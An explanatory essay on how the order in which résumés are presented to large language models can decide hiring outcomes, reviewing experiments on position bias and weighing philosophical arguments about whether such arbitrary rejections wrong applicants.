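# Arbitrariness from presentation order as a harm in automated decisions

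## How an applicant's place in the list can decide the outcome

Many employers now use software for the first reading of job applications. Some of that software runs on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can judge how well a résumé fits a job description. When an employer asks a model to compare several applicants, their files have to go in one after another, and the order can change the answer. Two applicants can get opposite results if their files are swapped, even when their résumés stay the same. This is called an order effect, or position bias in the technical literature.

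Much of the worry about automated hiring is that the software may reject members of some groups, such as women or ethnic minorities, more often than it should. An order effect need not disadvantage any group, because if the employer shuffles the files, every group comes first about equally often. But some individuals still lose because of where their file happened to be in the list. Whether that is just bad luck or something they can fairly complain about is a question for ethics and law as much as for engineering.

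### One vacancy, step by step

Suppose a firm advertises for a backend software engineer and a few hundred people apply. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that the single word "matching" covers several distinct decisions here, including finding candidates, checking whether a person meets the stated requirements and recommending an interview. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) describe how a screening system built around a language model can carry out such steps in sequence. The system collects the applications and prepares their text, and a control layer marks which words are the employer's instructions and which are only the applicant's evidence. The model then evaluates the applications, the system stores the assessment, and a recruiter or an automatic rule decides who moves on.

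Presentation order can affect the outcome at the evaluation step, depending on what the firm asks the model to do.

The firm can have the model score each résumé separately. The model receives a prompt (the whole text it has to respond to) containing the job description and one résumé, and returns a number out of 100, or simply "shortlist" or "reject". The next résumé goes into a fresh prompt and nothing carries over from the last one, so the model does not see the applicants in any order.

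The firm can instead ask the model to compare applicants. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) prints a short prompt of this kind in full. It gives the model a search query and two candidate profiles, asks which is the better match, and requires a reply of 1 or 2 with a very short explanation. The study used the prompt to grade search tools rather than to reject anyone, but an employer's version could look much the same. In a template like that, one applicant has to be Profile 1. The place a file occupies in the list or prompt is its slot.

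Scoring applicants one at a time avoids the problem, but Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, give two reasons a firm might compare them instead. Scoring requires feeding the model the same job posting with each file, which costs money, and the model can't take into account how the candidates relate to one another. A batch of résumés can now fit in one prompt. Even so, Du and Liu report that ranking a whole list at once often does worse than simpler methods unless the list is very small, so a sensible firm would probably filter the few hundred applications first and compare only a handful.

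Scoring alone also has problems. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score that best matched the model's own shortlisting decisions. The cutoff ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for two others, so a 60 from one model does not mean the same thing as a 60 from another. Scores can also tie. If forty applicants get 85, the firm has ten interviews to offer, and the software takes the first ten in its database, list order again decides who gets an interview.

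It can be hard to tell from the outside which method a product uses. JustLogin, a maker of human-resources software, lets a recruiter select several candidates and start an AI comparison, which produces a table. The recruiter sees a table whether the software puts all the files into one prompt, which gives each file a position in the prompt, or extracts the details of each résumé separately and assembles the table afterwards, in which case no file has a position.

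Du and Liu distinguish two faults that engineers need to repair separately. A model may favour the first place in the list, or it may favour the label that goes with it, such as "A" or "1", because of how often that label appeared in its training text. They call the second tendency token bias. The distinction makes little difference to the applicant, since she chose neither her place nor her label.

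### Where the order comes from

Employers keep applications in applicant-tracking systems, databases that list the candidates for each job and record each candidate's stage in the hiring process. The lists need a default order, which varies between products.

Tribepad lists the most recently updated application first unless the recruiter chooses another order, such as by surname. Hyrell also lists applications from newest to oldest. TrackerRMS's *Default Shortlist Order Options* describes a setting that lets administrators choose between alphabetical order, which was the existing arrangement, and the date each candidate joined the job's list. According to SAP's *How to Sort Candidates by Name in the Talent Pipeline*, the default in SuccessFactors is first name, then last name, though that may describe only how sorting by name works, not the order a recruiter first sees. In Workday's HiredScore,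 the employer's administrator sets the default sort column and direction, and users can change both.

An applicant's place in the list may depend on the day she applied, her name, or a setting that an administrator chose years ago and forgot. None of these seems to reflect a judgment about who would do the job well. Some of the resulting orders may also correlate with social advantage, which would make them worse than a random order.

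Other orders contain such a judgment. Oracle's *Redwood Experience* notes describe a sort option that lists the oldest applications first and orders those created on the same date by prescreening score, highest first. Oracle also lets recruiters sort by an AI rating of the whole profile, or of education, experience or skills. If a list sorted that way later feeds a comparison, the first rating affects the outcome twice, once openly and once through the applicant's position. The effect of position would amplify the earlier rating if the model favours the first position, and work against it if the model favours the last.

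All these settings control the list on a recruiter's screen. Many systems plausibly build the model's prompt by working down the same list, which would give the model the applicants in that order, but this is a guess. A developer could just as easily fetch the files in another order or shuffle them.

The hiring platform Applied already randomises the order of candidates' answers, though it adopted the policy with human readers in mind. Applied's *Use sift questions, scrap CVs and cover letters* explains that the aim is to prevent a candidate's place in the pile from disproportionately helping or hurting her. The Behavioural Insights Team, from which Applied spun out, tested the design on about 150 reviewers, who rated answers from 80 real candidates on a scale of one to five. The average rating was 3.35, but answers that came first averaged 3.52. That difference of 0.17 was the same as the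 gap between the top candidate and the twelfth, who was on the borderline for an interview.

Human reviewers have order effects even when they read one answer at a time, because they remember the last one. The same experiment found that an average answer scored better after a poor one and worse after an excellent one. A language model given a fresh prompt for each answer has no such memory, so scoring each answer separately removes the effect of its place in the list.

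Applied also does more than shuffle the applications once. Each reviewer sees a different order, the order changes again with each question, and the platform averages the scores. A candidate who comes late in one pile will probably come early in another. An applicant whose file goes into a single prompt once is scored from only one position, even if the order is random, so there are no other scores to average out the effect of that position.

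### Measuring the effect

Take two applicants, A and B, and a system that must name one of them the winner. The order effect for A is the difference that her slot makes to her chances:

order effect for A = P(A wins when first) − P(A wins when second)

P stands for probability. The files, the job and the instructions stay the same, and only the order changes. The result lies between −1 and 1. Zero means the order makes no difference to A. A positive number means she does better in the first slot (a primacy effect), and a negative number means she does better in the last slot (a recency effect).

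Now suppose A and B are equally good, and the system picks whoever is listed first 90% of the time. A wins with probability 0.9 from the first slot and 0.1 from the second, so her order effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Real models can favour one slot about this strongly. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three models on pairs of résumés matched in quality. When both candidates had the same gender, the favoured slot won between 87.6% and 93.6% of the time.

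B's order effect is also 0.8. The two effects are always equal when the system cannot declare a tie. B then wins from the first slot exactly when A loses from the second, so P(B wins when first) = 1 − P(A wins when second). Likewise, P(B wins when second) = 1 − P(A wins when first). Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that B's order effect equals A's, so both applicants gain the same amount from coming first. The system is not biased against B, and would have treated A the same way in her place.

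Suppose next that the firm tosses a fair coin to decide who goes first. Before the toss, A's chance of winning is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

and B's is the same. After the toss, one of them has a 90% chance and the other has 10%. Judged by each person's chances before anyone assigns the slots, the procedure treats A and B perfectly equally. Judged by what each of them gets afterwards, it does not. Philosophers and economists call these two standpoints ex ante and ex post; before-the-draw and after-the-draw fairness will do as plainer names.

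In a thousand such pairs, about 900 of the thousand rejected applicants will have been in the second slot. Each of those 900 would have had a 90% chance of being chosen if the two files had been presented in the opposite order.

B's chance is 50% only if a coin toss decides the order. If the firm's software always lists the newest application first and B applied a day before A, then A is listed first, and B's chance is 10% from the moment A applies.

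### Harm, wrong and group bias

Being worse off because of one's place in the list is different from having a legitimate grievance about it. To harm someone is to set back her interests, while to wrong her is to violate a claim she has against you. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A runner who loses a fair race to a faster runner has suffered a setback, but nobody has wronged her. An employer who throws away an application unread because of the applicant's religion has wronged her, even if the firm had cancelled the vacancy that morning and she could not have got the job anyway.

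B, in the second slot, has a fairly good case that the order harmed her. The size of the harm depends on what her chance is compared with. It was 80 percentage points lower than it would have been in the first slot, and 40 points lower than it was before the toss. But any competition for one job sets back the interests of whoever doesn't get it, so to show that the firm wronged her, B would need to identify something that it owed her and failed to give.

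The order of the files may have denied B a decision that wasn't arbitrary. A decision is arbitrary, in the sense most useful here, when it depends on something that does not serve the decider's own purpose. The firm wants the better engineer, and a coin toss that settles whose file goes in first gives it no information about who that is. But people often make arbitrary choices without wronging anybody, so B did not necessarily have a claim to anything better.

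Order effects differ from discrimination, the more familiar complaint about automated hiring. Discrimination law restricts decisions based on certain traits, such as race or sex, and a protected group is a group defined by such a trait. Someone who suspects bias against a protected group compares how often its members succeed with how often others do. That comparison can miss an order effect completely. If a thousand contests each paired a man with an equally good woman, in random order, women would be listed first in about half and would win about half, whether the order decided nearly every contest or none.

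Recent experiments suggest that an applicant's position in a list can affect the outcome even when tests detect no demographic bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction, yet candidates at the top of a list gained a small advantage. The position result comes from a single uncorrected check, and Vohra and Ravikiran describe it as comparable to the largest group difference they measured, not reliably bigger. Names are also a weak signal of race or gender. Roy and colleagues, working with Indian résumés, found no statistically significant link between scores and surnames associated with protected castes, but all four of their models picked the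 stronger résumé more often when it came second. Failing to detect group bias does not prove that a system is free of it, and Yin and colleagues found a modest preference for female candidates as well as a much stronger effect of position. Because the two effects can occur separately, a firm that passes a test for one has learned little about the other.

Shuffling the files can keep order bias out of an average, but it doesn't protect an individual applicant. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models favour résumé summaries written by AI, and randomised which summary came first. This spread any preference for a position evenly over the comparisons, so it could not distort the average. But an applicant has only one comparison, or a few, and for her, Yin and colleagues note, randomising the order only randomises who benefits from the bias.

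The hardest case is one in which the firm shuffles the files honestly and all groups, including men and women, do equally well, but B is listed second and loses to someone no better than she is. It is not obvious whether she has a complaint or, if she does, whom it is against. The firm chose to compare applicants instead of scoring them, and to ask the model only once. A software vendor may have written the prompt. The company that trained the model produced its preference for one slot, presumably without meaning to. B would have to say what she was owed and which of them owed it.

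## Breaking a tie and overturning a preference

B's complaint depends partly on how the system would have ranked her if slots had no influence. Suppose it ranks A and B equal. Someone has to lose, and the slot settles who. This is tie-breaking, and by the system's own measure no better applicant has lost. Now suppose the system ranks B higher, but A comes first in the prompt and wins anyway. The slot has overturned a preference. The firm used the software to find the better engineer, the software favoured B on the content of the files, and the firm rejected her all the same. ("Preference" here means only a regularity in which applicant the system picks. It doesn't require a language model to want anything.)

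If the comparison were rerun without the influence of the slots, B would get the job half the time in a tie. Her strongest complaint is then that she lost a chance to which A had an equal claim. Whether slots are a fair way to hand out such chances is a separate question. If the slots overturned a preference for B, the rerun would give her the job. She can then object that the firm didn't follow its own standard, without disputing how it judges engineers. The firm also has a reason to regret the result, because it hired the applicant it would have ranked lower.

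B's argument, however, assumes that the ranking had some merit. Yin and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, one of the three models they tested, picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although they had chosen the names to avoid racial and ethnic cues. If B outranks A only because the model favours her name, a presentation order that reverses the ranking takes away an advantage she had no claim to. Her argument is stronger if the ranking tracks ability, which a test of order effects alone can't establish.

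### Telling the two apart

If applicant B was listed second and lost, that single result doesn't show whether the order broke a tie or overturned a preference for B. Swapping the files and running the comparison again helps only a little. If A wins from both positions, the order made no difference. If whoever comes first wins both times, the order determined the outcome, but it may have broken a tie or overridden a small preference for either applicant.

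Yin and colleagues learn more by changing a setting called temperature. A language model produces text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable piece, so the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer. At temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives the answer "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, the software returns A every time at temperature 0 but only about six times in ten at temperature 1. Repeating the question at temperature 1 therefore shows how strongly the model favors A.

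Let P(B) be the share of comparisons that B wins when the two orders appear equally often. At temperature 0, P(B) should come out near 1, near 0.5 or near 0, because B wins from both slots, from one of them or from neither. The test combines that figure with the one at temperature 1:

| Verdict | P(B) at temperature 0 | P(B) at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for B | about 1 | above 0.5 |
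| Fragile preference for B | about 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Indifference | about 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robust preference stays the same when the order changes, while a fragile preference is a real leaning that an option's position can reverse. Any pattern other than these and their equivalents for A would count as inconsistent, and the researchers found none.

They illustrate the idea with made-up utilities, numbers that stand for how highly the system rates each applicant. They use the numbers only to build intuition and don't claim that real models have utilities. Let A be worth 5 and B 5.1, and let the first slot add a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0 the higher total wins:

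A first: A has 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 and B has 5.1, so A wins.

B first: B has 5.1 + 0.2 = 5.3 and A has 5, so B wins.

The first slot wins both times, exactly as it would if A and B were tied. To imitate temperature 1, add random noise to the first applicant's total, with every value between −0.4 and +0.4 equally likely. When A is first, she wins if 5.2 plus the noise is at least 5.1, which means the noise must be −0.1 or higher. That covers 0.5 of a range 0.8 wide, so her probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. When B is first, she wins if the noise is −0.3 or higher, and her probability is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. B also wins 0.375 of the time from the second slot, so over both orders

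P(B) = (0.875 + 0.375) / 2 = 0.625

The figure is above 0.5, which reveals the preference for B that the slot bonus had hidden.

In this example, at temperature 0, the better candidate wins in any order if the gap in merit is larger than 0.2. If the gap is smaller, the candidate whose position earns the bonus wins. If the firm shuffles the files and asks once at temperature 0, B loses to A half the time, although she is better and would always win without the bonus.

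At temperature 1 she loses 37.5% of these contests. She would lose the same share without the bonus, because she would then win with probability 0.625 from either slot. These losses come from the randomness, and the bonus only changes which contests she loses. A high temperature is useful for finding out what the system favours over many runs. A firm that raised the temperature but still ran each comparison once would replace arbitrariness from presentation order with arbitrariness from random sampling.

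B loses the whole job when the slot overturns a preference, even if the gap was only 0.1. For the firm, which loses 0.1 of whatever it was measuring, the result is little different from breaking a tie. If the slot can only reverse small gaps, overturned preferences will always involve people who were nearly equal, but only experiments can show whether the slot bonus is that small.

### The original résumé tests

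Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini write résumés for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and real estate agents, in four tiers of quality. For each model, they looked for pairs of résumés within a tier where the model did not consistently choose the same one. They then added four male and four female names to these résumés, comparing men with men and women with women. Testing every pair of names, with the names swapped between the résumés and the résumés shown in both orders, required 768 comparisons per model at each temperature.

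The share of comparisons that the first slot won, at temperature 1, depended heavily on the tier:

| Tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models showed primacy among the best résumés and recency among the weakest, though Llama switched a tier later than the other two. An applicant would therefore want to come first in a strong field and last in a weak one.

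The researchers suggest that a model may compare each résumé with a baseline learned from its training text, which would lead it to overrate the first résumé if it is above the baseline and underrate it if it is below. They admit that this explanation doesn't extend easily to three candidates. Given three résumés, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle one 82% to 92% of the time in every tier except the best.

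To test whether position was only breaking ties, the researchers ran 600 comparisons for each of twelve résumé pairs, one per model and tier. They used the names Ashley Williams and Emily Smith, which had produced little name bias when compared with each other. Five of the twelve pairs showed a statistically significant preference. GPT-4o-mini had two, each splitting 57% to 43%. Llama had three, the strongest at 66% to 34%. The main text describes one résumé as 1.5 times more likely to win, but 66 to 34 is nearly two to one. Claude 3 Haiku had none. A similar test on paint colours for a child's room found significant preferences in eight of twelve pairs, even though the models had picked the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0.

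One of the five résumé results, a split of 54% to 46%, barely reached significance and could easily be due to chance, given that there were twelve tests. The other four are clear enough to show that a fragile preference can exist between two résumés. Yin and colleagues call tie-breaking "relatively benign" and reserve their concern for cases like these, in which the order can make a model select an inferior option.

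The seven pairs without a significant preference may not all be ties, since 600 comparisons could miss a smaller preference. A very strong slot effect can also hide a preference from the test. If the last slot always wins, each résumé wins exactly half the comparisons, whatever the model would otherwise favour. In the worked example, if the slot bonus rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the first applicant wins under any amount of noise. P(B) then falls to 0.5, and the test indicates indifference even though B is still worth more. Claude 3 Haiku's even splits among mediocre and weak résumés, where the last slot won at least 99% of the main comparisons, could reflect real indifference or a preference that the slot effect hid.

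The researchers selected pairs that were close, so five in twelve is not an estimate of how often order overturns a preference among real applicants. The three models are also old, dating from 2024. The researchers repeated the colour test, but not the résumé test, on a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They found the same shift, with the first slot winning 91% of the time among the best colours and 2% among the worst.

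*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of value systems in language models, supports a more relaxed view. It treats order effects as a model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. The researchers fitted scores to the options to predict a model's choices, once with the answers from both orders averaged and once without. Averaging turns "always picks the first" into a 50–50 result, and it made the scores markedly better at predicting choices held out from the fitting. The researchers also found that order effects became rarer as models grew, although even the most advanced models still had some.

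This is decent evidence that most pairs which flip with the order are close to even. But a 57 to 43 preference is also close to even, and averaging would handle it better than recording a definite choice for whichever option came first. So the results are compatible with those of Yin and colleagues if order effects mostly break ties and sometimes reverse a weak preference. In that case, a firm that treated every such flip as a tie would sometimes reject the applicant its system favoured.

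### Newer experiments

Later studies cover more models, though none repeats the full temperature test. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. The first-listed candidate won 63.5% of the 30,690 usable decisions, compared with 56.9% for candidates with female names. When the names were replaced with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", A won 52.3% of the time, so the label had a much weaker effect than the position.

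The first candidate could win 63.5% of comparisons if position decided 27% of them, always in that candidate's favor, and the other 73% split evenly. The average can't show whether the candidates in that 27% were tied. Rozado set out to study gender, so he swapped the names between the two CVs and counted the wins by position afterwards. He also used closely matched CVs and treated a refusal to choose as an invalid answer, so one would expect a lot of tie-breaking.

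Vohra and Ravikiran changed both conditions by having their five models rank lists of four applications and allowing equal ranks. When the four files were identical except for a name or a small detail such as a hobby, the models tied them 100% of the time. Tie-breaking by slot therefore seems to come partly from prompts that require a winner. A firm with one vacancy still has to choose between tied applicants, but allowing ties lets it see the tie and decide how to break it.

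In other lists the four applications came from four different levels of quality, and the models tied none of these lists. Being listed first still raised an applicant by 0.11 of a rank on average (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one list in nine. Since there were no ties to break, the first slot probably reversed some rankings that the models would otherwise have given. The average doesn't show which ones, and the slot may have mattered only where a model rated two applications as nearly equal.

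An effect of 0.11 of a rank looks small beside the earlier results, perhaps partly because the models are newer. But Vohra and Ravikiran also used applications of mixed quality, allowed ties and asked for a full ranking, any of which could have reduced the effect. They ran most of the models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which an employer might not do.

### When one résumé is better by design

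Roy and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one was meant to be stronger. They started from a résumé that met every requirement of the job, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. For a backend engineer, one version might omit experience with SQL databases and another might add experience with Docker, a tool for packaging software. Experts in the relevant fields agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgments, so the order is reasonable but open to dispute.

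Each of the four models saw the pairs in both orders and could name the stronger candidate or declare a tie. The researchers report that Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé "58% more" when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro "45% more", but their wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If Nemotron picked the stronger résumé 40% of the time when it came first, a relative increase of 58% would raise that to about 63% when it came second, an order effect of about −0.23. An increase of 58 points would raise it to 98%, an order effect of −0.58.

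For the same two models, the stronger résumé won less than half the time when it was in the first slot. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, which doesn't follow if the models could declare ties. For example, the stronger résumé could win 40% of the time and the weaker one 25%, with ties in the other 35%. If the stronger résumé wins 40% of the time, the weaker one wins more often only if ties make up less than 20% of the answers. The researchers don't report how many ties there were.

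The experiment shows that the slot changes how often the better applicant wins. It doesn't show how often the slot causes the worse applicant to get the job. The better applicant has something to complain about whether the slot turns her win into a tie or a loss. If being in the first slot leads to a tie, her application depends on how the firm breaks ties, even though she would have won outright from the second slot.

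The same study gives somewhat better evidence of overturned preferences in lists of four résumés, which the researchers presented in all 24 possible orders. In aggregate, the models ranked the strongest résumé highest, choosing it more often than any other. They were most likely to choose it when it was last, and less likely the closer it was to the top. At least some of the wins it lost in the early slots must have gone to applicants the models otherwise ranked lower.

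### Long lists

A firm with a few hundred applicants could put far more than four files in a prompt. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested lists of 5 to 160 options. The tasks included medical diagnosis and question answering but not hiring, and most of the models were fairly small. Every list contained exactly one correct option, so any other choice was an error.

Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the models' answers clustered near the front. The clustering persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering of the options, which suggests that the models weren't just favouring low numbers. Prompt length alone didn't explain the fall in accuracy either. Adding up to 7,520 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one question-answering task by no more than two percentage points.

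In another experiment, the researchers found the wrong option that a model scored highest, then inserted the correct one at different places in the list. The later the correct option appeared, the more often the model still chose the wrong one. In hiring, a strong applicant near the end of a long list would have trouble displacing a weaker one whom the model had already read about.

An error on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that order overturned a preference, because the model might have been unable to recognise the right answer in any order. But pooling a model's answers over several shuffled orders raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on lists of 160, and shuffling could not have helped that much if the model had no leaning towards the correct option. So in a good number of cases the model favoured the right answer on balance and a single fixed order hid it, which is hard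 to reconcile with the idea that order matters only between options the model rates equally.

### Which slot helps

The favoured slot differs between studies. Of Rozado's 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate, and one, gemini-2.0-flash-thinking, favoured the second. The four models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the last slot.

The shift with quality that Yin and colleagues found might explain some of this. In half of Roy and colleagues' comparisons, no résumé did more than meet the basic requirements, and résumés like these may lead a model to favor the last one. But the last slot also helped in lists where the stronger résumé had extra qualifications. The two studies also used different models and prompts, and nobody seems to have varied these one at a time.

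The disagreement over which slot models favour matters to anyone who tries to use the preference on purpose. Du and Liu report that many recommendation systems built on language models score higher when the matching résumé appears near the start of the list. They therefore sort the candidates first with a cruder method, which turns the words of the job posting and of each résumé into numbers and compares the averages. Likely matches go to the front. With a model that favours the last slot, this order would put the most promising applicants at a disadvantage, so a firm that changed models could reverse the effect without noticing.

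### What remains unknown about real hiring

The hiring studies used synthetic applications and prompts that the researchers wrote themselves. None of these experiments observed an employer using a hiring product, and they do not show how vendors build their prompts or what a recruiter does with the answer. Roy and colleagues did not examine how recruiters use the assessments, and Vohra and Ravikiran state that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair.

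They also leave open how often order overturns a preference in practice, which depends on how closely matched the applicants are. In a mixed pile of applications, most gaps between applicants may be too wide for order to reverse. Rozado points out that finalists tend to have similar qualifications. If that is right, order would have the most influence near the end of the hiring process, when applicants have the most to lose.

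Even a firm that wanted to run the test as Yin and colleagues describe it might be unable to, because some reasoning models don't let the user set a temperature. It could still ask the model many times in both orders and count each applicant's wins. B can't run either test, and she can't tell from one rejection in one order whether she lost a tie or was the applicant the system ranked higher.

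## Whether a decision made for no good reason wrongs the person rejected

If B somehow learned that she lost because her file came second, she would probably object that this is no reason to reject anyone. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, examine complaints of this kind. Creel is a philosopher and Hellman a law professor, and they conclude that an isolated arbitrary decision does not, as such, wrong the person it affects. They don't discuss presentation order, but their argument should cover it if it works at all. The argument has three premises:

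1. An employer wrongs an applicant only if it violates a claim that she has against it.
2. The most plausible meaning of "that decision was arbitrary" is that the employer used a method which, on the evidence, served the employer's own aims badly.
3. Applicants have no claim that an employer pursue its own aims well.

It follows that an employer doesn't wrong an applicant merely by deciding arbitrarily. The first premise only spells out what a wrong is, and Creel and Hellman take it for granted. People might disagree with the other two.

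They limit the argument to fields where nobody has prescribed the criteria for a decision. This usually includes a private firm choosing an engineer, but not a criminal court, which has a duty to be accurate because so much is at stake. They also make an exception for employers who break a promise about how they will choose, and think the moral position changes when many employers exclude the same person.

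### Unpredictable, unconstrained or incomprehensible

The second premise needs defending because "arbitrary" can mean several things, including "unpredictable." An employer who decides unpredictably makes it harder for applicants to plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that applicants have a general right to predictable decisions. B can't predict her slot, or even which slot would help her, since that varies from model to model. But she can't predict who else will apply either, and that probably matters more. As long as a stronger résumé still improves her chances, she can plan which skills to acquire.

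"Arbitrary" can also mean unconstrained by any rule. Creel and Hellman think this complaint rarely applies to software, because an algorithm is a set of rules and gives the same result for the same input. "Pick the first" is a rule, and a clerk could follow it without reading any résumés. Real models don't always favour the same position, since their preference can change with the quality of the résumés, but at temperature 0 their answers are nearly always reproducible. A firm that shuffles the résumés, asks the model once and takes the winner is also following a rule. Creel and Hellman consider a procedure with a random step reproducible if it is described at a more general level.

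Almost any procedure passes this test if described generally enough, so passing it means little. They also treat the applicant as the input, which is accurate when a system scores each file separately. But the input to a prompt that compares applicants is a set of files in a particular order, so B can get opposite results with the same résumé against the same rival. Their assurance about algorithms doesn't cover this kind of inconsistency, though this doesn't yet show that B has a claim against it.

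In a third possible sense, a decision is arbitrary if nobody can understand its basis. Creel and Hellman accept that applicants have reasons to want an explanation, which may expose a forbidden factor such as race, tell them what to improve, or let them correct a mistake in their data. But none of these reasons requires the rule itself to be comprehensible. Creel and Hellman imagine an employer who announces that he will hire whomever he wants, by a method that neither he nor the applicants can understand, and they aren't convinced that he wrongs anyone.

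If B is rejected because of slot preference, the explanation "You were second in the list" is easy to understand, but it gives her nothing to improve and no data to correct. If she has a complaint, the explanation would only help her state it.

### A reason that serves whom

The remaining possibility is that an arbitrary decision is an unreasonable one. We then have to ask whose interests a good reason must serve. A bank could defend refusing a loan as in the public interest, because lending to people like the applicant would cause enough defaults to collapse the housing market. It could say the refusal is in the applicant's own interest, because she would default and ruin her credit. Or it could say that it wouldn't make a profit.

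If a bank has a duty to serve the public or the borrower, failing to do so is wrong for that reason, and calling the decision arbitrary adds nothing. Creel and Hellman therefore judge whether a decision is arbitrary by the decider's own interests, which is the sense introduced earlier. A decision that depends on the order of the files is usually arbitrary in this sense.

B would still have to show that another available method would have served the firm better over many decisions. Showing that the firm made a mistake about her isn't enough, because every method gets some people wrong. Creel and Hellman also judge the firm by the evidence rather than by how things turned out, so using a product that good evidence supported was reasonable even if it later performed badly.

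B can identify a better method more easily than most rejected applicants can, because B can point to the same model, with the same prompt, run again with the files swapped. Someone rejected by an ordinary scoring model would need to point to a more accurate model, which may not exist.

### Whether it is irrational to keep a known slot preference

On this view, a firm with no evidence of order effects in its software doesn't act arbitrarily. Once it has evidence, whether it acts arbitrarily depends on what it would gain by correcting the effect and what the correction would cost.

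In the earlier worked example, B was better by 0.1, but a firm that shuffled the files and asked the model once at temperature 0 chose A half the time. Its decisions were therefore worse by 0.05 on average than if it had always chosen B. Swapping the files and asking again would show that their order affected the choice, but not that B was better. To find that out, the firm could repeat the comparison at temperature 1. With forty runs, twenty in each order, B would come out ahead about 95% of the time.

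The firm could sensibly stop after two runs and treat the applicants as tied. Forty short prompts cost little compared with an engineer's salary, but a difference of 0.1 may not be worth much either, and the firm may doubt that its software measures merit that precisely.

The gain can be much larger with long lists. Lin and colleagues made models considerably more accurate on these by pooling their answers over several shuffled orders. A firm that expected a similar improvement in hiring would be acting against its own interests by still using a single order, unless the extra runs were very expensive.

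Slot preference can also serve a firm's aims if the firm sorts likely matches into the favoured slots, as Du and Liu do. If that sorting is reasonably accurate, the slot carries some information about merit, so letting it influence the result isn't arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense.

They define a method as arbitrary when good evidence suggests that it would fail, but they don't say whether this includes evidence that the firm could easily have collected and didn't. If it doesn't, a firm can avoid acting arbitrarily by never testing whether swapping two files changes the decision. It seems better to count evidence that takes almost no effort to get.

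### Why inefficiency may wrong nobody

Suppose the firm knows about the slot preference and could correct it cheaply, but doesn't out of laziness. Its method is now arbitrary by Creel and Hellman's definition, but they still deny that it wrongs B. They understand her complaint as a claim that the firm has a duty to her to do what is good for the firm, and they remark on "what an odd claim it is." A firm should take other people's interests into account, but it doesn't follow that it must serve its own interests well.

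Other cases support the view that a decision made for no good reason need not wrong the person rejected. For example, a firm that advertises an engineering job on a website few engineers read has made a poor choice by its own standards. Some good engineers lose a chance at the job, but it is hard to see what claim they have against the firm.

They also observe that a decision can be rational and still wrong. An employer might find that race or sex is correlated with some trait it wants, and so have a selfish reason to use it, but rejecting a qualified applicant because of her race would still wrong her. This shows that rationality isn't enough to make a decision acceptable, but not that the lack of a reason can never help make one wrong. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody owes anyone else efficiency.

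That claim weakens B's complaint most when presentation order overturned a preference for her. If the firm failed to follow its own standard, it served its own aims badly, which Creel and Hellman consider the firm's own business.

### Two identical files

B might argue instead that equality requires the firm to treat like cases alike. Creel and Hellman answer with an argument from the legal scholar Peter Westen, who wrote in 1982 that people are alike or unalike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike for a widget factory but not for a men's basketball team. Other legal scholars disputed Westen's conclusions for more than a decade.

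Suppose the factory's software selects the woman over the man. If the principle only requires the factory to apply its software consistently, the factory has done so. If it requires the software to detect that the two are equally good, then the fault is that the software finds widget makers less well than it could. Creel and Hellman conclude that this is the same complaint about inefficiency they have already rejected.

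Suppose A and B submit applications for the engineering job that are identical except for their names, and the model picks A, whose application came first. Westen's point is little help to the firm, because the files show that A and B are equal in whatever the firm wants from an engineer. They would be unalike only if the firm's purpose were to hire whoever is listed first.

B's complaint about equality must also be separate from any complaint about inefficiency. The widget factory could have hired the man in addition to the others, so it lost a good worker by missing him. The engineering firm has only one vacancy and does equally well with A or B. When it rejects B, it treats like cases differently without serving its own aims any worse. Creel and Hellman's second premise leaves out this complaint about equality.

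This is a gap in their argument, though B may not gain much from it. The firm has only one job to give, so it can't give A and B the same result unless it rejects both, which would help neither. Equality could require at most that they get the same chance, and shuffling the files might already provide that.

A firm drawing up a shortlist has more choice, since it could interview both A and B. If it has interviews to spare but writes a prompt that requires a single winner, instead of allowing ties as Vohra and Ravikiran did, it treats B differently from A and misses a good candidate. Both complaints then apply, as in the widget factory.

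### When equally accurate models disagree

Machine-learning researchers have studied a related form of luck. A developer can train several models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Some people's results then depend on which model the developer happened to keep.

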